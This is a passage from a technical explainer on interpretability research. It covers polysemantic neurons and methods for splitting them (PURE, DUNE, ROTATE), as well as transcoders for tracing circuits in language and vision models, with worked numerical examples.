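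Most neurons responded to several pairs, although the network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each pair and leave eight unused. Neuron 4, for example, responded to four of the eight pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more ways to solve the task with overlapping groups of neurons than with separate neurons, so training is more likely to find an overlapping solution. They haven't proved this, but the result shows that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has more neurons than features.

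The weights looked meaningless until the researchers put the columns for paired inputs side by side. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. Both inputs of one pair had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which together detect that pair. The researchers call such a group a feature channel code. Codes can share neurons, but not too many.

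A smaller example with made-up weights shows how this works. Inputs a and b form a pair, and c belongs to another pair:

| Neuron | Weight from a | Weight from b | Weight from c | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If a and b are both true, neurons 1 and 3 each have an activation of 1.5 and neuron 4 has an activation of 0, so the output is 3. If a and c are true instead, neuron 1 still has an activation of 1.5, but neuron 3 is off and neuron 4 has an activation of 2, so the output is −0.5. Neuron 1's activation doesn't distinguish the two cases, and its three equal weights don't show which inputs form a pair.

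Neuron 4 counteracts the other neurons. The network that Adler and colleagues trained contains similar neurons, with negative output weights. The weights from paired inputs to these neurons tend to have opposite signs, so the inputs cancel when both are true. Two unpaired inputs may both activate such a neuron, which then lowers the output.

To recover the formula, the researchers ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the one whose column correlated most with its own. In the small example, the columns for a and b both become (2, 0, 2, 1), so their correlation is 1. The column for c becomes (2, 1, 0, 1), which has a correlation of 0 with the other two. The researchers tested the method on networks of different sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. It recovered almost every pair when the network had trained on enough examples to learn the formula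 well. It required no activations or additional trained network.

The result is consistent with the argument about single edges, because the method compares whole columns and never interprets an edge on its own. But it also shows that a network can be readable even when many of its neurons are polysemantic.

However, the method requires the researcher to know in advance what every input means, as in the DNA networks of the 1990s, and that the formula consists of pairs. In the main example, each input also belongs to only one pair. If it belonged to two, its column would have to serve two codes, and matching it with a single other column would reveal at most one of the pairs.

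Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas that required four inputs to be true together. Errors appeared when the number of these combinations reached the number of hidden neurons, whether there were 16, 32 or 64. They attribute this to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer without too much overlap. In the two larger networks, some of the regular patterns weakened before training errors appeared. At about 15 to 20 combinations, more of the neurons with positive output weights began to have positive biases, which the theory doesn't predict.

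Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, including one trained on a simplified, one-dimensional vision task. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one matrix that decodes the previous layer's features and another that writes them into new codes. They have tried this only on small networks with an added embedding layer or several outputs, and describe the work as preliminary. In a middle layer of a language model, the incoming features are unlabeled, overlapping directions in the residual stream, so a researcher would have to identify them before comparing their columns.

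## Can a neuron be split by the earlier units that drive it?

Suppose a neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars. It has weights of 4, 3 and 1 from three earlier neurons and no bias. On a photograph of lipstick, the earlier neurons have activations of (1, 0, 1), so their contributions are (4, 0, 1). On a photograph of a boar, their activations are (0, 1, 1) and their contributions are (0, 3, 1). The pre-activation is 5 for the lipstick and 4 for the boar, so the two pictures are much easier to tell apart by the contributions.

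Several methods for splitting polysemantic neurons assume that unrelated features usually reach a neuron through different earlier units, as they do here. If so, grouping inputs by how much each earlier unit contributes to the neuron should also group them by feature.

### Clustering the contributions

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to the image classifiers ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The method has four steps:

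1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, multiply every activation in the previous layer by the gradient of the neuron's activation. For an active ReLU neuron with direct connections to that layer, this gives the contributions.
3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each list to the nearest one.
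4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, compute the contributions and find the nearest centre.

The network itself doesn't change. In the example above, the lists (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) would end up in different clusters.

One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both lipstick and boars, and PURE separated the two. It also separated printed letters from orcas in a second neuron, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in a third. Other splits are harder to judge. One neuron's images formed two groups, white spots on dark, round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could be two features or one feature in two settings.

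Splitting the images into two groups made each group only slightly more uniform for most of the 2,048 neurons in the layer, but much more uniform for a few hundred, which are probably the more polysemantic ones. Of five neurons the researchers picked at random, three looked polysemantic, and one of these seemed to have three features, which two clusters can't separate. K-means also requires the number of clusters to be set in advance.

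### Contributions or activations?

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes an earlier method that clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer. It separated apples from sports fields in one neuron. But a layer's activations also reflect things in the image that don't affect the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it most also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations a great deal but have little to do with why the neuron fires.

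To compare the two methods, the researchers cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and turned the crop into a vector with CLIP. Distances between these vectors should be small within a cluster and large between clusters. PURE did better than activation clustering in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. In ResNet-101, it did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a separate image model.

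CLIP's groupings aren't always reliable, however. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP put the windmills and the dogs into different groups. PURE can also make mistakes. Two neurons had many top images from a single class, such as lacewings (a kind of insect), and the contributions within that class were so similar that they dominated the clustering.

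### Building the split into the network

A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of inputs, so researchers can't switch it off or generate an image that excites it. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead added new channels to ResNet-50. They looked for channels important for two image classes, compared the average contributions for each class, and counted a channel as polysemantic if the cosine between the two averages was below 0.5. Channel 1660, for example, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine of 0.47.

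The method replaces such a channel with three. The first lacks the connections that mainly serve the second class, and the second lacks those that mainly serve the first class. Connections that serve both would now count twice, so a third channel contains only these and the network subtracts it. With the weights from the example above, this gives

(4, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (4, 3, 1)

The researchers tested all the polysemantic channels in the layer on images they hadn't used for the split. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original channel's activation and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The third channel stayed close to zero.

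This study also gives some direct evidence for the assumption of separate routes. When two classes shared a channel but their contributions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, the class names were almost always far apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. So different contributions tend to indicate different features. The reverse is less certain, because two unrelated features could still have similar contributions.

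The method requires class labels and handles only two classes at a time. It also can't find a feature that isn't tied to a class, such as a texture.

### Dividing the weights without labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for both class labels and a third channel. The method collects a unit's strongest activations from a dataset, computes the contributions for each one, and scales them to a length of 1 so that only their proportions matter. It then looks for dense clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself and leaves out ambiguous points. Each cluster gets a subunit and a representative, an average of the cluster's contributions.

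The next step divides the original weights among the subunits. If an earlier unit matters much more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If it matters to several clusters but not to the rest, their subunits share the weight. If there is no clear difference, all the subunits get an equal part.

In the lipstick example, the scaled representatives are about (0.97, 0, 0.24) for lipstick and (0, 0.95, 0.32) for boars. Suppose a cluster wins a weight if its entry is more than twice as large as the other cluster's. Lipstick wins the first weight, boars win the second, and they share the third:

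| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Lipstick (1, 0, 1) | Boar (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lipstick subunit | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Boar subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The subunits' values add up to the original pre-activation for every input, including inputs outside the dataset, because their weights add up to the original weights. DUNE divides the bias in the same way. If the neuron has a nonlinear function, the network has to apply it after adding the subunits. For example, subunits with values of 3 and −2 add up to 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU to each subunit first would give a total of 3.

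The example uses a factor of two, but DUNE chooses the factor separately for each unit. It tries 20 values and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own cluster compared with the others.

### Results on DINOv2

The main tests used DINOv2, an image transformer. The researchers split the 768 coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not the 3,072 neurons inside the layer. Those neurons are the earlier units here, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of their activations. The coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so their low scores before splitting don't show how polysemantic ordinary neurons are.

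On average, DUNE divided each coordinate into eight subunits. The researchers compared these with sparse autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the layer had coordinates:

| Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86% |
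| DUNE subunits | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29% |

Coherence is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most, where 100 means they are all identical. The next column is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a unit's activations and the presence of a single concept in new images. Accuracy, the measure of faithfulness, is how well the model classifies images when the new units replace the original layer output. The autoencoders lose accuracy because they reconstruct the output imperfectly, while DUNE reproduces it up to rounding errors.

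A value of 34.09 means an average correlation of only 0.34. This is much better than 0.10, but a single concept still predicts little of what most subunits do.

The coherence score is also not fully independent of DUNE. It measures similarity using DINOv2's own representation in the layer being split, and the layer computes that representation partly from the activations that DUNE clusters. The researchers noticed a similar problem with two alternative methods that clustered the representation directly. These methods reached a coherence of about 80 but were worse than DUNE at predicting from one concept.

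Three vision-language models also compared grids of top images from different methods and chose DUNE's in 67% of comparisons. They chose those from an older method, semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, in 78%, but that method reduced the classification accuracy to 78.28%.

The advantage was smaller in some other networks. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the judges ranked DUNE fourth of six, and the correlation with one concept rose only from 18.2 to 18.53.

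Bağcı and colleagues also ran each method three times on the same data to see whether it found the same units. The average similarity between runs was 91.66% for DUNE and 86.85% for the most stable sparse autoencoder. But each autoencoder run started from different random weights, while DUNE has no random start and varies only because of small numerical differences in the clustering. The result doesn't show that DUNE would find the same subunits in a different set of images.

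### Removing objects from captions

If a subunit represents cakes, switching it off should affect how the model handles cakes and little else. Bağcı and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images. For each image, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and estimated how much each subunit contributed to the model answering "Yes" rather than "No". They then suppressed the subunits with the largest effects and had the model write a new caption.

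The researchers did this for 2,955 pairs of an image and an object, with many different settings. The following settings each removed the object from about half of the captions:

| Units suppressed | Captions without the object | Other objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 52.9% | 60.4% |
| DUNE subunits | 54.1% | 67.0% |

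The subunits therefore allow more precise changes than the original coordinates. Suppressing more of them removed the object from 69% of captions, but only 56% of the other objects remained.

A caption counted as a success if it no longer mentioned the object, even if the new caption was wrong. One caption replaced a dog with a bird, and another replaced a train with a tractor. The researchers also chose the subunits separately for each image, by their effect on the answer rather than by a label. So the experiment doesn't test whether a subunit that looks like a cake detector on its top images is the one the model uses for cakes.

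### Results on language models

In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, DUNE divided each output coordinate of an MLP layer into about 25 subunits. One coordinate's automatically generated description was about mathematical limits and infinity, but its 24 subunits included some for sports statistics, copyright notices and sounds of distress.

The scores were mixed. In one test, a language model saw five passages, four of which activated the same unit, and had to find the one that didn't belong. It succeeded 20.3% of the time for the original coordinates and 20.8% for the subunits, compared with 20% for guessing. The subunits' score rose to 38.3% when only passages that reached 75% of a subunit's maximum counted as activating it. The subunits seem to have clear meanings when strongly active but also respond weakly to a lot of unrelated text. Sparse autoencoders avoid many such weak responses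 by design.

However, the subunits had the highest simulation score of any method in that layer, though it was still only 8.3, compared with 1.5 for the original coordinates. Some autoencoders scored higher than the subunits in another layer of Gemma and in Qwen3 0.6B.

### Does an exact split have to be right?

DUNE's split leaves the network unchanged, but so does any other division of the weights that adds up to the original, so this exactness doesn't show that the subunits correspond to anything the network represents. For example, the weights (4, 3, 1) could also be split into two copies of (2, 1.5, 0.5), or into (−10, 5, 7) and (14, −2, −6). On the lipstick photograph, the last pair gives −3 + 8 = 5, the same total as the original weights.

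In a control experiment, the researchers divided DINOv2's weights at random. The resulting subunits were still exact, but their coherence was 35.71, slightly below that of the original coordinates, so they were no easier to understand. The evidence for DUNE's division therefore has to come from the tests of coherence, prediction and steering.

These tests show that clustering the contributions helps, but they don't single out one division. In an experiment with about four subunits per coordinate, the researchers used the same margin for all units instead of choosing one for each. Almost any value gave a coherence between 62 and 65, even though the margin determines which subunit gets which weights.

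HDBSCAN chooses the number of subunits from the data, but that number also depends on the smallest cluster it is allowed to form and on how many activations it receives. The researchers adjusted these settings so that DUNE would have about as many units as the autoencoders. With other settings, the average number of subunits in the same DINOv2 layer was about 4 or 11 instead of 8.

### Features that the dataset doesn't show

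A feature can get its own cluster only if it appears among the inputs collected. PURE uses the top 100 images, so it would probably miss the weaker response to dogs in ResNet-50's snow neuron. DUNE is less limited because it uses more inputs. In DINOv2 it used the 400,000 strongest activations of each unit, roughly a sixth of the sample, but it would still miss a feature that is absent from ImageNet.

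A feature that the split misses can be mistaken for the features it found. PURE assigns every new image to the nearest cluster, even if the image is unrelated to any of them, and DUNE gives every weight to some subunit. If a third feature in the lipstick example produces activations of (1, 1, 0) in the earlier neurons, the lipstick subunit has a value of 4 and the boar subunit a value of 3, so both features appear to be present when neither is. ROTATE, by Avrahamy and colleagues, splits neurons using only their weights, so it doesn't require choosing a dataset.

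### When the routes aren't separate

The assumption behind these methods can fail when two unrelated features reach the neuron through the same earlier units. If the only important input is a neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars, the contributions are the same in both cases, and no clustering algorithm can separate them. The difference might be visible in earlier layers, but PURE and DUNE use only the previous layer. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering over several layers as future work.

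A neuron can also detect a single feature through several pathways. The InceptionV1 neurons for dogs' heads, for instance, get their input from separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Clustering the contributions would probably split such a neuron in two. The split could be a useful description of how the neuron works, but it wouldn't mean that the neuron is polysemantic.

Transformers create a further difficulty, because an MLP neuron's input weights connect to coordinates of the residual stream instead of identifiable earlier neurons. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies each coordinate by the corresponding input weight and clusters the results. These products depend on the choice of coordinates. For a neuron with input weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the products (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common. If we rotate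 the stream by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0) and the inputs become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Both inputs now give the product (1, 0), although the neuron's pre-activation is unchanged.

Contributions from earlier neurons, computed with virtual weights, would not have this problem. CircuitLens uses a related method to cluster inputs for the hidden units of transcoders.

### The output weights stay the same

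PURE and DUNE split only the input side of a neuron. After the subunits are added together, the neuron still has one activation and one set of output weights. In a connection graph, the lipstick and boar subunits would have different incoming edges but identical outgoing ones.

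## Can a neuron be split using its weights alone?

PURE and DUNE need a dataset, and both leave the neuron with a single set of output weights. In 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues introduced ROTATE, which splits one weight vector at a time without running any text through the model. Researchers can therefore apply it to a gated neuron's output vector as well as its two input vectors.

ROTATE starts from the researchers' finding that neurons linked to a single concept usually have high kurtosis in vocabulary projection, meaning that a few tokens have far more extreme scores than the rest. If a polysemantic neuron's weight vector is a mixture of several such directions, it could have low kurtosis even though each direction has high kurtosis. ROTATE looks for these directions, which the researchers call vocabulary channels.

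High kurtosis results from training. In OLMo-2-7B, the token scores of a typical output vector were close to normally distributed before training. Their kurtosis rose sharply early in training, most in the middle and final layers.

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, interpret a departure from the normal distribution in the opposite way, as a sign that a neuron is entangled. The two ideas don't conflict, because their measure describes how a neuron's output varies across inputs, while kurtosis here describes how a vector's scores vary across tokens.

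### Finding one channel

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has 100 tokens. "Ride" and "riding" each have the unembedding column (1, 0), "wait" and "waiting" each have (0, 1), and the other 96 tokens have (0, 0). A neuron with the weight vector w = (1, 1) gives all four words a score of 1, and the kurtosis of its scores over the vocabulary is about 23. The vector v = (1.41, 0) has about the same length but gives nonzero scores only to "ride" and "riding", and the kurtosis of its scores is about 48.

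To find such a vector, ROTATE adjusts v step by step to minimise

loss = −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w)

K is the kurtosis minus 3, so it is 0 for a normal distribution. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalizes directions that point away from w. Without the penalty, the search could return any direction that singles out a few tokens, even one unrelated to the neuron.

The number λ sets the balance. In the example, the cosine between v and w is 0.71. Turning w into v lowers the loss from −1.52 to −1.62 when λ = 0.5, but raises it from −0.91 to −0.86 when λ = 0.3, so with λ = 0.3 the search wouldn't turn the vector that far.

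The search produces v from w with a Householder reflection:

v = w − 2 (h · w / h · h) h

Here h is a learned vector with one number for each dimension of the stream. With h = (−0.41, 1), the formula turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). A reflection never changes a vector's length, but with the right h it can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty in the loss ties a channel to its neuron. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and using two gave almost exactly the same results as using one.

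### Finding the others

Repeating the search usually finds the same channel again, so after each round ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores by setting those scores to zero in all later rounds. It also masks some badly trained tokens from the start, because the extreme lengths of their embeddings would draw the search toward them.

The researchers ran 50 rounds for each weight vector. In a 20-round test, the channels accounted for 78% of a vector's length on average with masking and 19% without.

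Masking hides words from the calculation but leaves their direction in the neuron. Suppose the first round in the example finds v and masks the two riding words. The original vector w then singles out the two waiting words, and it has no penalty because its cosine with itself is 1, so the second round would return w. Someone who labelled this channel "waiting" would miss that it still responds to riding.

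Channels in real models overlap too. In the best setting Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the absolute cosine between two channels of the same neuron averaged 0.22. Subtracting each channel from the weight vector before the next round would avoid the problem in the example, but in their tests this reconstructed the original vector less well.

Unlike DUNE's subunits, the channels don't add up exactly to the original weights. But they are fairly stable. Across four runs on 50 neurons with different random starting points, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

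### The channels of one neuron

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it activates positively on technical text about comparisons and signs, such as a statement that x − y equals x + (−y), and negatively on phrases about delay or duration, such as "it wasn't until 1817".

The channels help explain both. One channel of w_gate singles out "negative", and one channel of w_in singles out "negative" and "positive". On text about signs, the gate opens and w_in · x is positive, so the activation is positive too. In the published example, w_in · x is 1.76 and the activation is 2.76.

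Another channel of w_gate and one channel of w_in both single out "until". Kurtosis ignores the sign of the scores, so a channel can single out words that a vector responds to negatively. In "it wasn't until 1817", the gate opens but w_in · x is −2.25, so the activation is −4.53.

In the output vector, channels with positive skew contain words and symbols that the neuron promotes when its activation is positive, including "negative", "positive", dashes, and closing brackets in code. Channels with negative skew contain words that it promotes when its activation is negative, including "wasn't", "didn't", "wait", and words for "until" in several languages.

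This account is much fuller than a single list of top tokens, but it uses only a few of the neuron's 150 channels and predicts the sign of the activation, not its size.

Other neurons are harder to interpret. Neuron 6528 in the same layer has input channels for riding, for donkeys and horses, and for words containing "gl". Its output channels suppress words about riding and mechanics and promote words about parents.

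### Are the concepts in the weights?

The search could find a concept already in the weight vector, or it could distort the vector until a few related words stand out. For 20 Gemma neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the ordinary projection of the whole vector. About 97% of these tokens were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

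The paper concludes that the channels reveal words that ordinary projection misses. However, randomly chosen words would also have a median rank near the middle of the list. Channels with negative skew may explain part of this, since their meaningful words are at the bottom of the list and the words at the top may be noise. The ranks alone can't show that the words are related to the neuron, so the evidence has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

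For the main tests, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the channels of w_gate to test the input side. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the first set produced significantly higher peak activations in the neuron, on average, than the second. The researchers call the share of channels that pass faithfulness:

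| Layer | ROTATE channels | Autoencoder features, described the same way | Autoencoder features, existing descriptions | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 33% | 17% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 35% | 24% |

The random baseline passes only about a third to a half as often as ROTATE, so many channels reflect something about their own neuron. But 29% to 54% of the channels fail, even though the test isn't very demanding, since with 40 sentences in each set, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations is enough to pass. Sentences on almost any single topic will activate a neuron a little more or less than a mixture of unrelated sentences, which may be why the baseline's pass rate is well above the 5% expected by chance.

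Some failures may come from the test itself. One gate channel of neuron 6528 singles out "school" and is described as dampening the neuron's response to that topic. If the description is right, sentences about school should lower the activation, so the channel would fail the test.

### Splitting weights with autoencoder features

The autoencoder columns in the table come from another way to split a neuron. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream has thousands of features, each with its own direction. To split a weight vector, researchers compute its dot product with every feature direction and keep the features with the highest values, in this case 15 per neuron. For example, if a vector is (3, 1, 0.2) and three features lie along the three axes, the dot products are 3, 1 and 0.2, so keeping two features would leave out the third.

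Avrahamy and colleagues adapted this procedure from earlier work on erasing concepts from a model's weights. The procedure uses the same set of features for every neuron in a layer, while ROTATE searches separately for each neuron. The autoencoder has to learn its features from activations, so the method still needs data. The 15 features with the highest dot products may also be near duplicates, which would make the decomposition less complete than the autoencoder allows.

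### Simpler methods

The researchers tested whether a neuron's concepts were visible in its ordinary token scores, which would make a complicated search unnecessary. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens as one channel, masked them, took the next 50, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of these channels passed the sentence test, a lower share than in the random baseline.

They also tried FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals that likewise looks for distributions far from normal. They applied it to the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to the weight vector, and 25% of the resulting channels passed, about the same as the baseline. The samples are small, but ROTATE's pass rate in the same layers was much higher, at 46–47%. This suggests that keeping each channel close to the original vector matters, as well as looking for high kurtosis.

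### How many of a neuron's inputs do the channels cover?

A neuron could have several accurate channels and still fire mostly for reasons that none of them describes. To test this, Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 of the 1,000 inputs that activated each gate vector most. For each input, they found the top channel, meaning the one with the largest dot product with the residual stream. They then gave a language model the input and five descriptions, one of the top channel and four of channels from other neurons, and asked it to pick the one that best explained the activation.

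The judge picked the right description 49–60% of the time, compared with 36–49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 20% expected from guessing. FastICA scored 18%. The repeated lists of 50 tokens scored 4%, so the judge nearly always preferred a description of some other neuron to one based on such a list.

Part of ROTATE's score must come from lucky guesses. If the judge recognised the right description in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 49–60% means it recognised the description in 36–50% of cases. The inputs also come from the strongest 0.05% of a sample of 2 million tokens, so the result provides little evidence about weaker activations.

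Finding the channels requires no data, but the tests used descriptions that the language model wrote from each channel's 50 top tokens and a few passages that strongly activate it. Since each channel points partly in the direction of w, those passages will often activate the neuron too. A description could therefore be accurate because of the passages, even if the tokens were misleading. Repeating the tests with descriptions based on tokens alone would show how much the weights contribute.

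### What does removing a channel show?

The researchers also removed channels from w_gate. If v is a channel scaled to a length of 1, the new vector is

w − (w · v) v

Removing an input's top channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged.

Some of this follows from how the researchers chose the channel. Removing v lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x). The penalty in the loss tends to keep w · v positive, and the top channel is by definition the one with the largest v · x. For example, suppose w · x is 3 and two channels both have a w · v of 0.5, but their v · x values are 6 and 0.4. Removing the first channel lowers w · x to 0, while removing the second lowers it only to 2.8.

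A direction can produce this effect without having a meaning. If v pointed in exactly the same direction as x, removing it would make w · x zero, whatever the text was about.

The experiment does show how large the effect is. One channel out of 50 accounts for nearly all of the neuron's activation on that channel's inputs, which the definition of a top channel doesn't guarantee. But the experiment doesn't test the channel's description. A better version would use new sentences that fit the description, then check whether removing the channel stops the neuron from firing on them without changing its response to sentences that fit other channels.

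The output side needed a different test, because all of a neuron's output channels act at once when it fires. The researchers multiplied w_out by up to 400 and inserted it in place of a token in a prompt that encourages the model to repeat each item. They then counted the words the model generated. Removing a channel made that channel's top 50 words appear about 87–90% less often.

Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those words 14–24% more frequent on average. The standard deviation was between 55 and 60 percentage points, so some individual changes were large. The averages show that the channels are partly separate, not that each can be removed without affecting the others. The test also measures only what the model can extract from a greatly enlarged weight vector, not how the neuron affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

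### Combining the channels into a description

For 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of 25 w_gate channels and 25 w_in channels into one text of up to 50 words. They wrote separate texts for positive and negative activations. A language model then chose whether each text or another description of the same neuron better explained a given activation. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the model's answers disagreed.

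ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons against the descriptions by Choi and colleagues on inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation. The second competitor was a description based on the neuron's 20 strongest inputs and its ordinary vocabulary projections. ROTATE beat it most clearly on the same middle range and on text from a different dataset, but the two nearly tied on the top 100 inputs.

The tie fits other evidence that strong activations are already fairly easy to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the top neuron activations are about as interpretable as those of transcoder units. Splitting the weights seems to help most with a neuron's weaker responses.

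The rules of the comparison favoured descriptions that listed many themes. The researchers told the judge to let a description win if any one of its themes explained the example, and not to penalise the other themes. In one comparison, a neuron had fired on C++ code for looking up a host name. Both descriptions were mainly about sleep, but ROTATE's also mentioned code snippets, and it won. In another, a neuron had fired on "poem". The description by Choi and colleagues mentioned poetic forms and beat ROTATE's, which listed code, numbers, syllables and coupons. The comparison therefore rewards recall but hardly tests precision. Graduate students made similar choices to the judge's, but they followed the same rules.

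ROTATE's 50 channel descriptions could also draw on more text, with up to five passages each, or 250 in total, compared with 20 for the second competitor. This greater variety may explain some of ROTATE's advantage on weaker activations.

### Concepts without matching words

ROTATE can find a concept only if a group of tokens stands out for it. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track a token's position. It may also miss broader contexts that people can express in many words. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, an online post, leaves open whether neurons close to a token's embedding are more likely to be monosemantic and whether every important token has such a neuron.

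The researchers chose the layers for their main tests because vocabulary projection should work well there. When they tried other layers, about 50% of Llama channels passed the sentence test in layers 4 and 8, compared with 71% in layer 18. In Gemma, the share stayed between 43% and 47% in all five layers they tested, from 2 to 24. They list the small number of layers and models as a limitation, and no independent group appears to have replicated the results.

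The search also takes far more computation than an ordinary projection. The paper reports a total of 3.8 hours on one graphics processor for a layer of Gemma, but its figure of 11 minutes per round for 5,000 neurons implies about 17 hours.

### Matching inputs to outputs

Splitting w_out identifies a neuron's output channels but doesn't match them to its input channels. In neuron 9005, the sign of the activation separates two groups of outputs. But if a neuron activates positively for both lipstick and boars, it adds the same mixture of output channels to the residual stream in both cases.

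Channels would also make a connection graph much larger. With 50 channels per weight vector, the virtual weight between one neuron's w_out and another's w_gate becomes 2,500 dot products, and the later neuron's w_in adds another 2,500. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest using channels to find more precise circuits but haven't yet built such a graph.

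## Do connections become clearer between learned features?

A connection between two polysemantic neurons combines the interactions between every pairing of their features. Splitting the neurons only partly solves this, so some researchers replace them with units that are more likely to have a single meaning and interpret the connections between those units.

Sparse autoencoders provide such units, but it is hard to connect them through an MLP layer. An autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, so tracing how a feature before the layer affects one after it means going through all of these neurons and their nonlinear functions. A gradient measures this effect for only a single input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature.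 The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

A transcoder receives the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output. It has many more hidden units than the layer has neurons, but only a few of them are active at a time:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

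Each hidden unit has an encoder vector f_enc, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector f_dec, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. These correspond to a neuron's w_in and w_out. Training minimises

loss = (distance between the two outputs)² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term rewards accurate imitation, and the second keeps most units at zero. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 hidden units per layer, eight times the number of neurons.

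Once transcoders have replaced the MLP layers, an earlier unit contributes directly to a later unit's pre-activation by

activation × (f_dec · f_enc)

Only the activation depends on the input, so we can compare the fixed products for the unit that responds to English surnames and the one that responds to Polish surnames to find out whether English surnames would affect a later unit as Polish ones do.

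This is the same formula as for two neurons in GPT-2, so a transcoder doesn't make the edges easier to compute. It helps only if its units are easier to understand than neurons. In models with gated neurons, it also simplifies the graph, because a transcoder unit has one encoder vector while a gated neuron has two input vectors.

The units do seem easier to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the examples that most strongly activated 50 transcoder units and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the autoencoder features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared transcoder units with neurons on two automated measures of interpretability. The transcoder units scored substantially higher, even when the researchers set the neurons' weaker activations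 to zero.

### Identifying a unit from its connections

In nine "blind case studies", Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether connections are enough to identify a unit. They picked units at random from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activated them. They could use the weights and the activations on numbered prompts, but couldn't read the prompts. In a stricter version, they also couldn't check which first-layer units were active, because these often reveal the words.

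They investigated one unit under the stricter rules as follows:

1. They chose a prompt that strongly activated the unit and computed the contributions. The largest was 3.5 and came from a unit at the current token. No contribution from the earlier context exceeded 0.23.
2. They followed the fixed connections of the unit that contributed 3.5 back to the first layer. One of the strongest led to a unit whose encoder vector best matched the embedding of "All".
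3. They did the same for the second-largest contributor, which led to "All" with a space in front.
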